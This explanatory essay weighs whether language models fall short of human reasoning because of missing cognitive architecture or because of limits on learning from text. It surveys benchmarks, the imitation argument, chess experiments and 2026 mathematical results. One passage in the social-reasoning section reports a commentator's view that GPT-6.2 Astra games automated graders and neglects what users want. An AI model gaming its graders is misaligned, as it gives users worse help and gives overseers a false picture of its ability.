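# Human reasoning and language models: missing cognitive architecture or a limit of learning from text?

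## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text. These models now write software and get full marks in hard mathematics contests, yet people still reason better in some situations, including some that look easy. One explanation is that the models lack parts that human minds have, such as lasting memory or control over their own thinking, and that engineers could supply them. In that case, it makes sense to keep today's models and build onto them. The other explanation is that no system that learns from text could close the gap, however it was built, so adding parts to today's models will never be enough.

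### How a language model is made and run

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, each a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A model can have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion weights.

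*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. *Pretraining* comes first, on text that can run to trillions of tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really follows more probable. Training maximises the sum of log P(token | the tokens before it) over the whole text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good replies. After that comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and training changes it towards whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from a second network that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic checker that gives +1 for a correct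 solution and −1 for a wrong one.

After training, the weights normally stop changing. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on systems that keep a library of skills outside the model, concludes that with fixed weights, all adaptation has to come through the input. The input is limited by the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more, according to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026). A model can learn a new task from a few examples in the window, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model loses what it learned once the examples are gone.

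Much of what looks like thinking in current systems happens in that window. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and it can use that reasoning in the next step because its words go back into the window. The *harness* is the software around the model that controls what the model sees, what it keeps and which tools it can use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the harness to an operating system. The model only turns tokens into tokens and has no lasting state, and the harness gives it stored memory, tools and a schedule.

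### The parts of a mind

Long before language models, researchers used the term *cognitive architecture* for the fixed parts of a thinking system and how they connect. Psychologists usually include a *working memory* (a small store for what the mind is currently using), a long-term memory, perception, and some kind of control that decides what to do next.

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, implements such a list as a running program. Its long-term memory stores if-then rules, facts and past experiences separately, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes. In each cycle, Soar compares the conditions of its rules with the contents of working memory, and the matching rules determine what it does. When the rules don't settle the choice, Soar sets up a smaller problem to settle it and passes the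 result back up. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) identifies this mechanism as Soar's signature. Soar also saves the result as a new rule so that it doesn't have to solve the same problem again. ACT-R, the other famous example, has similar stores. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) attributes the differences between them to purpose. ACT-R's makers mainly wanted to model people, including how long they take to recall a memory, while Soar's mainly wanted to build a capable general agent.

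Van Duijn and colleagues map a language model onto this scheme, treating the context window as working memory, the weights as long-term knowledge, and the files that a harness keeps as something like a notebook. The mapping is useful but loose. A context window can hold several novels, far more than human working memory can, and Soar adds to its own rules as it runs, while a model with fixed weights does not add to its long-term knowledge.

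### The same brain with and without paper

Arithmetic shows how much one part can matter. The writer Matthew Crawford, quoted in First Things' *Your Brain On Paper*, gives the example of 356 × 911. Someone doing it mentally might work out 356 × 900 = 320,400, then 356 × 11 = 3,916, but many people will have forgotten the first number by the time they need to add the two. With a pencil, the same person gets 324,316 without much trouble. The person has the same brain and knows the same multiplication tables in both cases, and only the memory is different. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers use pen-and-paper multiplication in *The Extended Mind* to argue that the brain does some of the operations and leaves the rest to things outside it.

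Paper does not fix every failure, though. Someone who never learned how to carry needs lessons instead. And if a coffee stain covers one digit of the problem, neither paper nor lessons will help, because the answer depends on information missing from the page.

### Three places a shortfall can come from

Language models can fall short in each of these ways, and the remedies differ just as much.

The stained digit corresponds to information missing from the data. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove an upper bound on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. For example, the sentence "I'll be there at six" does not specify the place, and training on more text would not reveal it. The bound holds however the words are represented, even for a perfect learner with infinite text. It is less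 clear how much the bound constrains real models, because the proof counts earlier conversation as part of the context that the listener lacks, whereas a chatbot usually has that conversation in its context window.

The missing lessons correspond to the *training procedure*. Here the data would suffice and the network could do the task, but training fails to teach it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example. The researchers trained a tiny two-layer network to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. When they trained it in the standard way, on problems and answers, it got under 1% right. When they included worked steps at first and removed them a few at a time, until only problems and answers remained, the same design got 100%. The worked steps are extra data, but they contain nothing that the problem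 does not already determine. Under standard training, the network learned the digits towards the two ends of the answer but not the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. A twelve-layer network failed on the same digits. A much larger model can do better, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which one with two billion weights reached 95%, but that model levelled off as well.

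The second explanation, illustrated by the person without paper, is that the problem lies in the *design of the running system*, meaning which memories, tools and checks are available during the work. van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model with a harness may show an ability that the bare model lacks. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well when given explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

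A *principled ceiling* is a limit that applies to every learner trained on text, whatever its size or design. The clearest example of a proven one is the bound on recovering a speaker's meaning. An *architectural limit* applies to one design and disappears when that design changes. The multiplication failure fits neither definition well, because the same small network overcame it with different training and no new components. Anyone who attributes a failure to one of the two explanations first has to rule out that different training would fix it.

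### Who argues for which

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues for the missing-architecture explanation. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's and has never read anything, yet it can navigate and handle objects in new situations. Tenenbaum concludes that intelligence starts from a built-in capacity for a *world model*, an internal model of how a situation works that can predict the results of actions. The paper proposes building this capacity first and adding language later, as happens in children. A language model would then translate sentences into small programs that represent possible states of the world, and the programs would do the reasoning. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues that a different part is missing. Sun thinks language models closely resemble human intuition, which is quick and associative,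 but need to be combined with slow, deliberate thinking that relies on working memory.

The best-known argument that learning from text has a ceiling is an essay by Jake Browning and Yann LeCun. As The Decoder reported, they say that most human and animal knowledge never takes verbal form, so a model could train on language until the heat death of the universe without coming close to human intelligence.

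LeCun's wider case is harder to place. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun objects that a pure language model has no world model and does not search for an answer, which are complaints about design. LeCun also objects that expert-written answers can never cover the endless variety of questions, which is a complaint about training. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor whose firm backs LeCun's company, LeCun rules out human-level AI from text alone, which is a claim about data. All of these could be true together, but they need separate evidence. For example, giving a model a good search procedure would address the complaint about search but not the one about text.

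### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for three changes that a researcher could make.

| Change | If a part is missing | If text has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Add the part and keep the training data the same | The gap closes on tasks that need the part and stays open on others | Scores rise to the ceiling at most, and a remainder survives every added part |
| Train on more text | Modest gains, because more examples do not supply the part | Gains that shrink towards a level that no design can pass |
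| Compare a text-only learner with one that has senses | Little difference, unless senses are the missing part | The text-only learner stays behind on whatever text leaves out, at any size |

Each of these comparisons can mislead. Adding a part to a model is a clean test of the missing-architecture explanation only if the part brings in no new information about the world. A notepad or a checking step meets this condition because it stores or rearranges what the model already has. A camera or a search engine adds information, so if a camera closed the gap, the result would also fit the explanation that learning from text has a limit.

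More text is the weakest of the three tests, because on both explanations progress eventually flattens. The twelve-layer network that could not multiply shows how little a plateau proves: a larger network made no difference, and there was no ceiling. What would count is a range of different designs and training methods all flattening at the same height on the same text. (Some researchers accept neither explanation and hold that text prediction has no cap at the human level; they expect the curve to keep rising.)

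Senses fit both explanations, since a missing sense could be a missing part of the architecture or a missing source of information. Recorded images and video help to tell these apart, because they supply information without giving the model a body that can act. If recordings are enough, the model lacked information, but if a learner has to act and watch what happens, the missing thing looks more like a part of the architecture. The comparison also has to match the amount of data, because sight adds a great deal of data as well as a new kind. Gamble reports LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text in a large model's pretraining.

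We also can't assume we know what text leaves out. Sun cites work by Marjieh and colleagues in which a text-only model judged how similar pairs of colours were, with the colours given as computer codes. Its judgments correlated with people's at between 0.6 and 0.9. That is remarkable for a model with no visual input, though a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's judgments.

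The leading models no longer learn from text alone, which complicates nearly every claim in this debate. Developers also train them on images and sound, and reinforcement learning adds signals that documents do not contain, such as whether a person preferred a reply or whether a program ran. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge this about the most capable models, and van Duijn and colleagues use the term "LLM" for systems that process images and tool commands as well as for language-only ones. "Text-based learning" can therefore mean pretraining on text alone, text plus rewards, or text plus rewards, images and sound, and a claim about it has to specify which. A proof about text-only learners does not automatically apply to a model that has also learned from photographs, and that model's successes do not refute a limit on what can be learned from text.

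## Where do people still outperform the best models?

People still do better than the best models on some very easy questions, mostly about pictures, and on some kinds of judgement that are hard to score. But the gap that both explanations address has been shrinking quickly, and many of the failures people still cite come from models two or more years old. Language models now settle open problems in mathematics. They have also caught up with people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

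### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google test of 544 questions that most people find easy. The team started with embarrassing AI mistakes shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. In one, the model has to say how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models in use in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if ordinary people would find a failure absurd. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the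 Easiest Questions*).

The families are meant to separate a model's *ceiling*, what it can do at its best, from its *floor*, what it does every time. (This ceiling is specific to one model and is unrelated to any limit in principle on learning from text.) Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^4, and the chance that all four succeed is p^4. These are 99% and 24% for p = 0.7, and almost 100% and 89% for p = 0.97. A test that gives credit for any success would score these two models nearly the same, although only the second is useful for work that nobody checks.

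Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on the lenient score, which gives credit for any success. On the strict score, which requires consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%. The weakest of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got 19% on the strict score, although its lenient score was above 98%.

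For the best models, random slips would explain most of the fall from about 97% to 86%, since small error rates multiply. The fall matters a lot to anyone who wants to hand a job to a model, but it isn't a sign that an ability is missing. A model that answers a question correctly on most tries already has the necessary knowledge, so gaps in the training data are an unlikely cause. A checking step or different training seems more likely to help. The scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the team picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

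### Most of the errors are in seeing

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers on Google's test, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), by a different group of researchers, found a similar pattern in 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 visual tasks that people solve intuitively. In 53% of the failures, the model misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. In another 41%, it failed to infer something the picture only implies, such as what someone intends to do. Errors in abstract reasoning accounted for just 5%. The most common single mistake was missing the one visual cue that determined the answer.

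This would explain why extra reasoning doesn't help much. A model that has the picture wrong can reason well and still reach the wrong answer. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives examples from leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. When asked to copy a word from an image, a model may notice that it is misspelled but give the correct spelling anyway. A model counting rings may list coordinates, which looks like careful measurement, and get a different wrong total each time. Another misses an animal hidden in zigzag stripes because it takes in the local details without combining them. A model may also report that a person is looking at the viewer when the head faces forward but the eyes look away. The researchers warn that these examples don't show how common each mistake is, or that longer reasoning causes any of them. They suggest letting models look at the image again while they reason, instead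 of relying on their own description of it as they tend to now.

The gap between people and models looks smaller on more ordinary questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that at least 85% of human participants got right. All eleven strong models in the study solved 261 of them, and only two were missed by nine or more models. On another 18 questions, all eleven models were right and at least half of the participants were wrong. If images and text lacked something these questions require, every model should fail on the same ones, which almost never happened. This evidence is limited, though, because many of the questions come from established benchmarks, which developers may have worked to improve on, while Google's team wrote new questions to catch current models out.

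### Picking good research

AI researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to choose problems worth solving, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The results of two tests of it in 2026 seem to conflict.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers and 50% for guessing. Newer models scored near chance or below it when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

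Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that a model chose experiments better than experts did. They wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting pretraining data, and recruited 24 experts with experience at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding model wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single AI chip. Efficiency depended on how much of that time a person or model needed to reach a given score, so a model that needed 20 hours when the best expert needed 40 was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

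The most obvious difference between the two tests is feedback. In Jaffe and Sherburn's setup, a score normally comes back in under ten minutes, so a model that guesses wrong can try something else. With the pairs of proposals, it makes one judgement and gets no feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of their tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. That fits the idea that models depend on quick feedback, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the score visible.

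The tests also measure success differently. Jaffe and Sherburn could score submissions by how well they performed, but research proposals have no answer key, so Baig and colleagues used expert preferences, and the experts often disagreed. Even after the experts discussed their disagreements and the team kept only the ratings the experts were strongly confident about, their estimated agreement was the 77% given above. A model with good but unusual judgement would therefore score badly. In the comments on *TASTE*, one reader estimated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the model had little opportunity to think or look things up. The test also has only 92 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A score of 60% is therefore only about two standard errors above guessing, and a score slightly below 50% is probably no different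 from guessing.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so they did not measure the ability to choose a good one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested both choosing questions and designing studies in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) points the other way, so this difference does not neatly reconcile the results. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models matched researchers on the broad direction but fell far behind on the concrete approach. However, this method rewards guessing what a field will do next, so it gives no credit for a better idea that nobody in the field had.

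Even with quick feedback, models had a clear weakness in distinguishing real improvements from luck. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had no good way to make this distinction. People had no advantage in originality here, since none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

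### Forecasting

Language models used to forecast world events worse than professional forecasters, but the best now come close to matching them. The answers can take weeks or months to arrive, so models don't seem to be simply bad at judgement without quick feedback. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built around language models. On a scale where zero is a tie and negative numbers mean that the bots lost, the bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935).

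People keep a small advantage at the very top, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. They held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots matters too, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people and might not be the right tool at all. By August 2026, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thought they were close. (de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support the change of mind.)

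So slow feedback can't be the whole problem. A forecasting question has a fixed wording and eventually a right answer, so developers can check their bots against thousands of old questions. Nobody can do that for the question of which research proposal is better. Models may struggle where there are no right answers to train on, rather than wherever answers come late. Their weakness would then be a shortfall in training, and people's advantage might be smaller than it seems, given how often the experts disagreed.

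### Which older failures are still there?

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) is a large survey of reasoning errors. It divides them into fundamental failures, which come from how models are designed and trained and affect many tasks; limitations in one area, such as social reasoning; and robustness problems, where a small change to a question changes the answer. Most of its examples of everyday and social reasoning come from models of the GPT-4 generation, up to OpenAI's o1-mini, so each type of failure needs checking against results from newer models.

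Robustness problems persist, as Google's test shows, and so does at least one fundamental failure, weak *inhibitory control*, or trouble suppressing a habitual response. A model makes this mistake when it corrects a misspelled word it should copy. Another failure classed as fundamental, difficulty working out a hidden rule from limited evidence, no longer separates the best models from people, at least in the games of ARC-AGI-3. Song and colleagues attributed such failures to the models' basic design and next-token training. Later models overcame one of them, which is a reason for caution about applying that explanation to the rest.

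The evidence on social reasoning is thinner. The survey covers *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. GPT-4 struggled with theory-of-mind puzzles that are easy for children. o1-mini could solve many of the standard ones, but small changes still caused errors. For current models, the best evidence is one commentator's experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also writes that the model is very good at producing output that automated graders score highly. If that is the cause, the model may understand people well enough, but reinforcement learning has trained it to score well with graders instead.

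The survey also lists biases, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned or changing an answer when the same facts are reworded. These hardly belong on a list of human advantages, because people have the same biases and models partly learned them from human writing.

### What remains to be explained

Five gaps are left for the two explanations to account for:

- Reliability: the best models can answer almost any easy question, but they don't do it every time.
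- Perception: models misread pictures that people take in at a glance, and reasoning for longer helps little.
- Judgement without quick feedback: models do well when they can test an idea and see a score, and much less well when they have to decide which idea deserves testing. Forecasting is the exception.
- Learning on the job: models do improve within a task. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still getting better after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. But its weights don't change, so the next task starts from the same point unless the harness has saved some notes, while a person comes away from the work with more skill.
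- Physical skill: language models can now steer robots, but people are still far better at handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places.

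## Does learning from human text cap a model at human level?

According to one argument for a ceiling on learning from text, a model that learns by copying what people write can't become better than the people it copies. If that were true, better memory or control might close the remaining gaps with humans, but could never make a model better than the best human authors.

### The imitation argument

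Pretraining pushes a model to give high probability to whatever the author wrote next, including the author's mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the argument. Suppose k people answer the same questions, and each answer in the training data comes from one of them, picked at random. If person i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x), a perfect imitator gives that answer with probability

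f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)].

The imitator's expected score is then the average of the people's scores, so it can't be higher than the best person's score. If three people get 40%, 50% and 60% of the questions right, the imitator gets 50% on average. More data wouldn't help, since the imitation is already perfect.

The proof assumes that every person answers from the same information as the imitator, and that the imitator draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned. Both assumptions can fail for a language model, and the imitation argument does not hold when they do.

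### Predicting can be harder than writing

The best-known reply is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models.) The essay's main examples are texts whose authors knew something that a reader can't yet see.

Some text is harder to predict than to write, such as a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A model reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 first and has to work out 89 for itself. That is just tedious with small numbers. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, writing the line still takes one multiplication, but predicting the factors means solving a problem so hard that common encryption systems have relied on it.

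Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string. It is quick to compute but designed to be infeasible to reverse. Anyone can write a page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from, but predicting those texts from their hashes would require reversing the function.

The theorem still holds here, but it no longer supports the imitation argument. Judged only by the list, its author is a perfect factoriser, because every product comes with the right factors. A model that matched this apparent skill would be far better at factoring than the person who typed the list.

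Nobody needs a model to predict lists of primes, but the same reasoning applies to scientific papers. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened, so predicting the results section before reading it requires knowing how that part of the world works. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, in which doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. One patient, who farms bats, comes in with a cough and later gets a fever. A model could guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To do much better than that over many patients, it would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

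Another difference is that an author may spend hours on a page, revising earlier lines, whereas in pretraining a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. Yudkowsky also points out that predicting a person's errors is different from being error-prone. An actress who can predict a person's slips and imitate them on stage isn't as careless as that person.

### An incentive is not an ability

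Yudkowsky went further and wrote that GPT's task is, as a mathematical truth, harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments the next day that part of what a brain does is predict the input from its senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. Kulveit mentions a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to model the results of an enormous number of particle collisions. Kulveit argues that perfectly predicting what the cells of a retina will register is as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, so the two tasks can't be ranked by difficulty. In this view, people and models differ in the data they try to predict and in "cognitive architecture and ways how the systems are bounded".

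Brains and models are both "bounded" in that they have limited computing power, so they have to use it where it helps most. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could guess the next nonsense word someone was about to make up. Kulveit answers that a model with limited resources would devote little computing power to this, since it would take a huge amount and improve the model's predictions very little.

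In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that the post was meant to rebut only the imitation argument. Its claim was that being human isn't enough to do GPT's task well, and Yudkowsky agreed that the broader comparison Kulveit had attacked would be false. Kulveit agreed that learning from human text doesn't cap a model at human level, but still thought that parts of the post's reasoning didn't support this.

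Even if training rewards an ability, a real network may not be able to learn it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human preferences, made this point in the same thread with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extraordinarily hard. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random still wins a third of the time, which takes no special ability. We can therefore infer little about a system's ability from the difficulty of a task it is nowhere near doing perfectly. The small network that failed to learn multiplication under standard training is a real example of a network falling short of what its training rewards, since that training rewarded every correct digit.

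Christiano also asked whether a model thinks well in order to predict people, or thinks well *by* predicting people. One test is to ask the model directly for the outcome of a news story, and then ask it to predict what a person reasoning step by step would conclude. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. Christiano expected this kind of copying to be the most useful in practice. A copied method can still give new answers. For example, a child who has only copied the procedure for long division can divide two numbers that nobody has divided before.

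Scott Alexander adds in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a training objective doesn't describe the thinking it produces. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing algebra is thinking about algebra. Alexander also cites predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that brains learn by predicting their next sensory input. If that theory is right, "it only predicts the next thing" is roughly as true of people as of models, so it can't explain the difference between them.

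Other ceilings are still possible. Some argue that errors accumulate when a model writes step by step, or that words leave out part of what their speakers mean. Neither argument depends on the model being an imitator.

### A chess model that outplayed its sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the imitation argument on chess, where ratings measure skill. They took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained language models with 50 million weights to predict the text of each game, character by character. The models never saw a board or received the rules. Three models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

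The important variable was the *temperature*, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with exactly the probability it has learned, as the theorem assumes. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose each of three players finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise makes a personal favourite blunder. A perfect imitator of all three plays the best move 40% of the time and each blunder 20% of the time. Always playing the most probable move therefore gives the best move every time, because the players' blunders all differ.

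At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to only about 40% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents a few decisive blunders.

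The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not varied enough, because stronger players agree more often about what to play, so a vote among them cancels fewer individual mistakes. They found less variety at higher ratings, but they could measure this only in positions that appear many times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

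So a model trained only to predict can beat every individual it learned from. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make, and Zhang and colleagues say that they found a way to remove errors but have no evidence that it leads to solutions a human expert could not devise. A rating of 1500 is also far below a master's.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, had predicted that a model trained on every human chess game would still lose badly to Stockfish, because it would be predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves rather than trying to win. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answered that texts often give the outcome before the events. If each training game began with the winner, one could write "White wins" and have a good enough predictor fill in the moves. titotal granted that this might beat the best human but still called it pattern matching on human games. The Lichess experiment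 doesn't settle the question, because the strongest players in its data were rated 1500.

### The pull towards probable text

Even if learning by prediction doesn't cap a model's ability, it still affects the mistakes the model makes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what kinds of mistakes should result from training a model on autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the ones before it. A system built to find probable text should do better when the right answer is probable, even on tasks where probability has nothing to do with correctness.

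They tested this with simple ciphers, among other tasks. When each letter of a message was shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a common cipher on the internet, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer online, it gave a fluent but completely wrong answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Overall, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which a person would find about equally hard to do by hand.

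A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that had also gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It did much better than older models, which had struggled to form acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 got 99.9% of these right and 100% of the usual kind. But it used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms, and its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

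o1 is now two years old, and these particular scores are probably out of date. The tendency itself may not be, given that leading models in 2026 sometimes correct a misspelled word they were asked to copy. It isn't a ceiling, though. Further training shrank it, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that handing such steps to ordinary computer code might remove it, which would make it a fault in the design. But it does show where imitation should hurt most. A discovery is by definition something nobody has written, so a pull towards familiar text works against it.

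### Learning from results

Steve Newman's *Process vs. Product*, written when GPT-4 was new, describes a related weakness of learning from text, which is that text mostly records finished work. A model can train on the Sherlock Holmes stories but not on how Conan Doyle arrived at the plots, and on working programs but not on the hours of debugging behind them. Schools teach long multiplication by showing children the steps, while most of the internet just has the answers. One remedy is to record people at work. Newman describes a Google tool that learned from programmers' successive edits and then wrote a program the way a developer would, starting with a bare skeleton and filling it in. But a recording doesn't capture what a programmer thinks during a five-minute pause, and Newman argues that a model trained this way would still not exceed human skill.

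Newman's example of a way past that was AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. Its developers first trained it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. After that it played thousands of games against versions of itself, and training strengthened the moves that led to wins. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games altogether and beat the original. (AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves, so its strength did not come from training alone.)

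Reinforcement learning does something similar for language models when a computer can check the answers. If R(y) is the reward for an attempt y, training changes the weights to increase the average reward:

maximise E[R(y)], where y comes from the model itself.

In the simplest form, each update moves the weights in the direction that makes y more probable, scaled by R(y), so attempts that earned +1 become more likely and those that earned −1 become less likely. Pretraining uses almost the same update, except that y comes from a human author and always counts as correct. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the shift from pretraining to this update as maximising reward instead of only minimising prediction errors.

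The imitation argument no longer applies once a model trains on its own attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, using an approach that no textbook contains. Pretraining would leave that approach improbable. Reinforcement learning rewards it regardless of whether any person would have written it, so the model uses it more often, gets more reward and eventually relies on it.

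The method still needs some early attempts to succeed, because otherwise there is nothing to strengthen. Learning from human text makes the first attempts sensible enough that a few of them work. The method also needs a way to check the attempts. Newman wondered how anyone would grade a million computer-written novels, and choosing good research proposals poses the same problem.

Newman doubted that language models would soon write out long chains of reasoning, and expected that if they did, it would take training specific to each kind of task. The doubt was too pessimistic, but the expectation about training was closer to what happened. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do "academic in 2024", because developers had by then added so many other kinds of training.

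### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

An internal OpenAI model has solved a problem that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve, which should not happen if human text capped models at the level of the best human writers. In May 2026, it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported at the time.

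*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* summarises a distinction by Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, between three ways an AI could solve an open problem. *Grinding* produces an enormous proof that works but explains nothing, *connecting* applies an idea from one area to a problem in another, and *constructing* builds a whole new piece of mathematics. Sanderson puts the unit distance result under connecting. A defender of the imitation argument could reply that the model only recombined ideas that people had already written down. That may be so, but this claim is much weaker than the imitation argument. Much human research also combines existing ideas, and the model was trained on more mathematics than any one person could read. It joined two parts of that mathematics to produce something that nobody had managed in 80 years.

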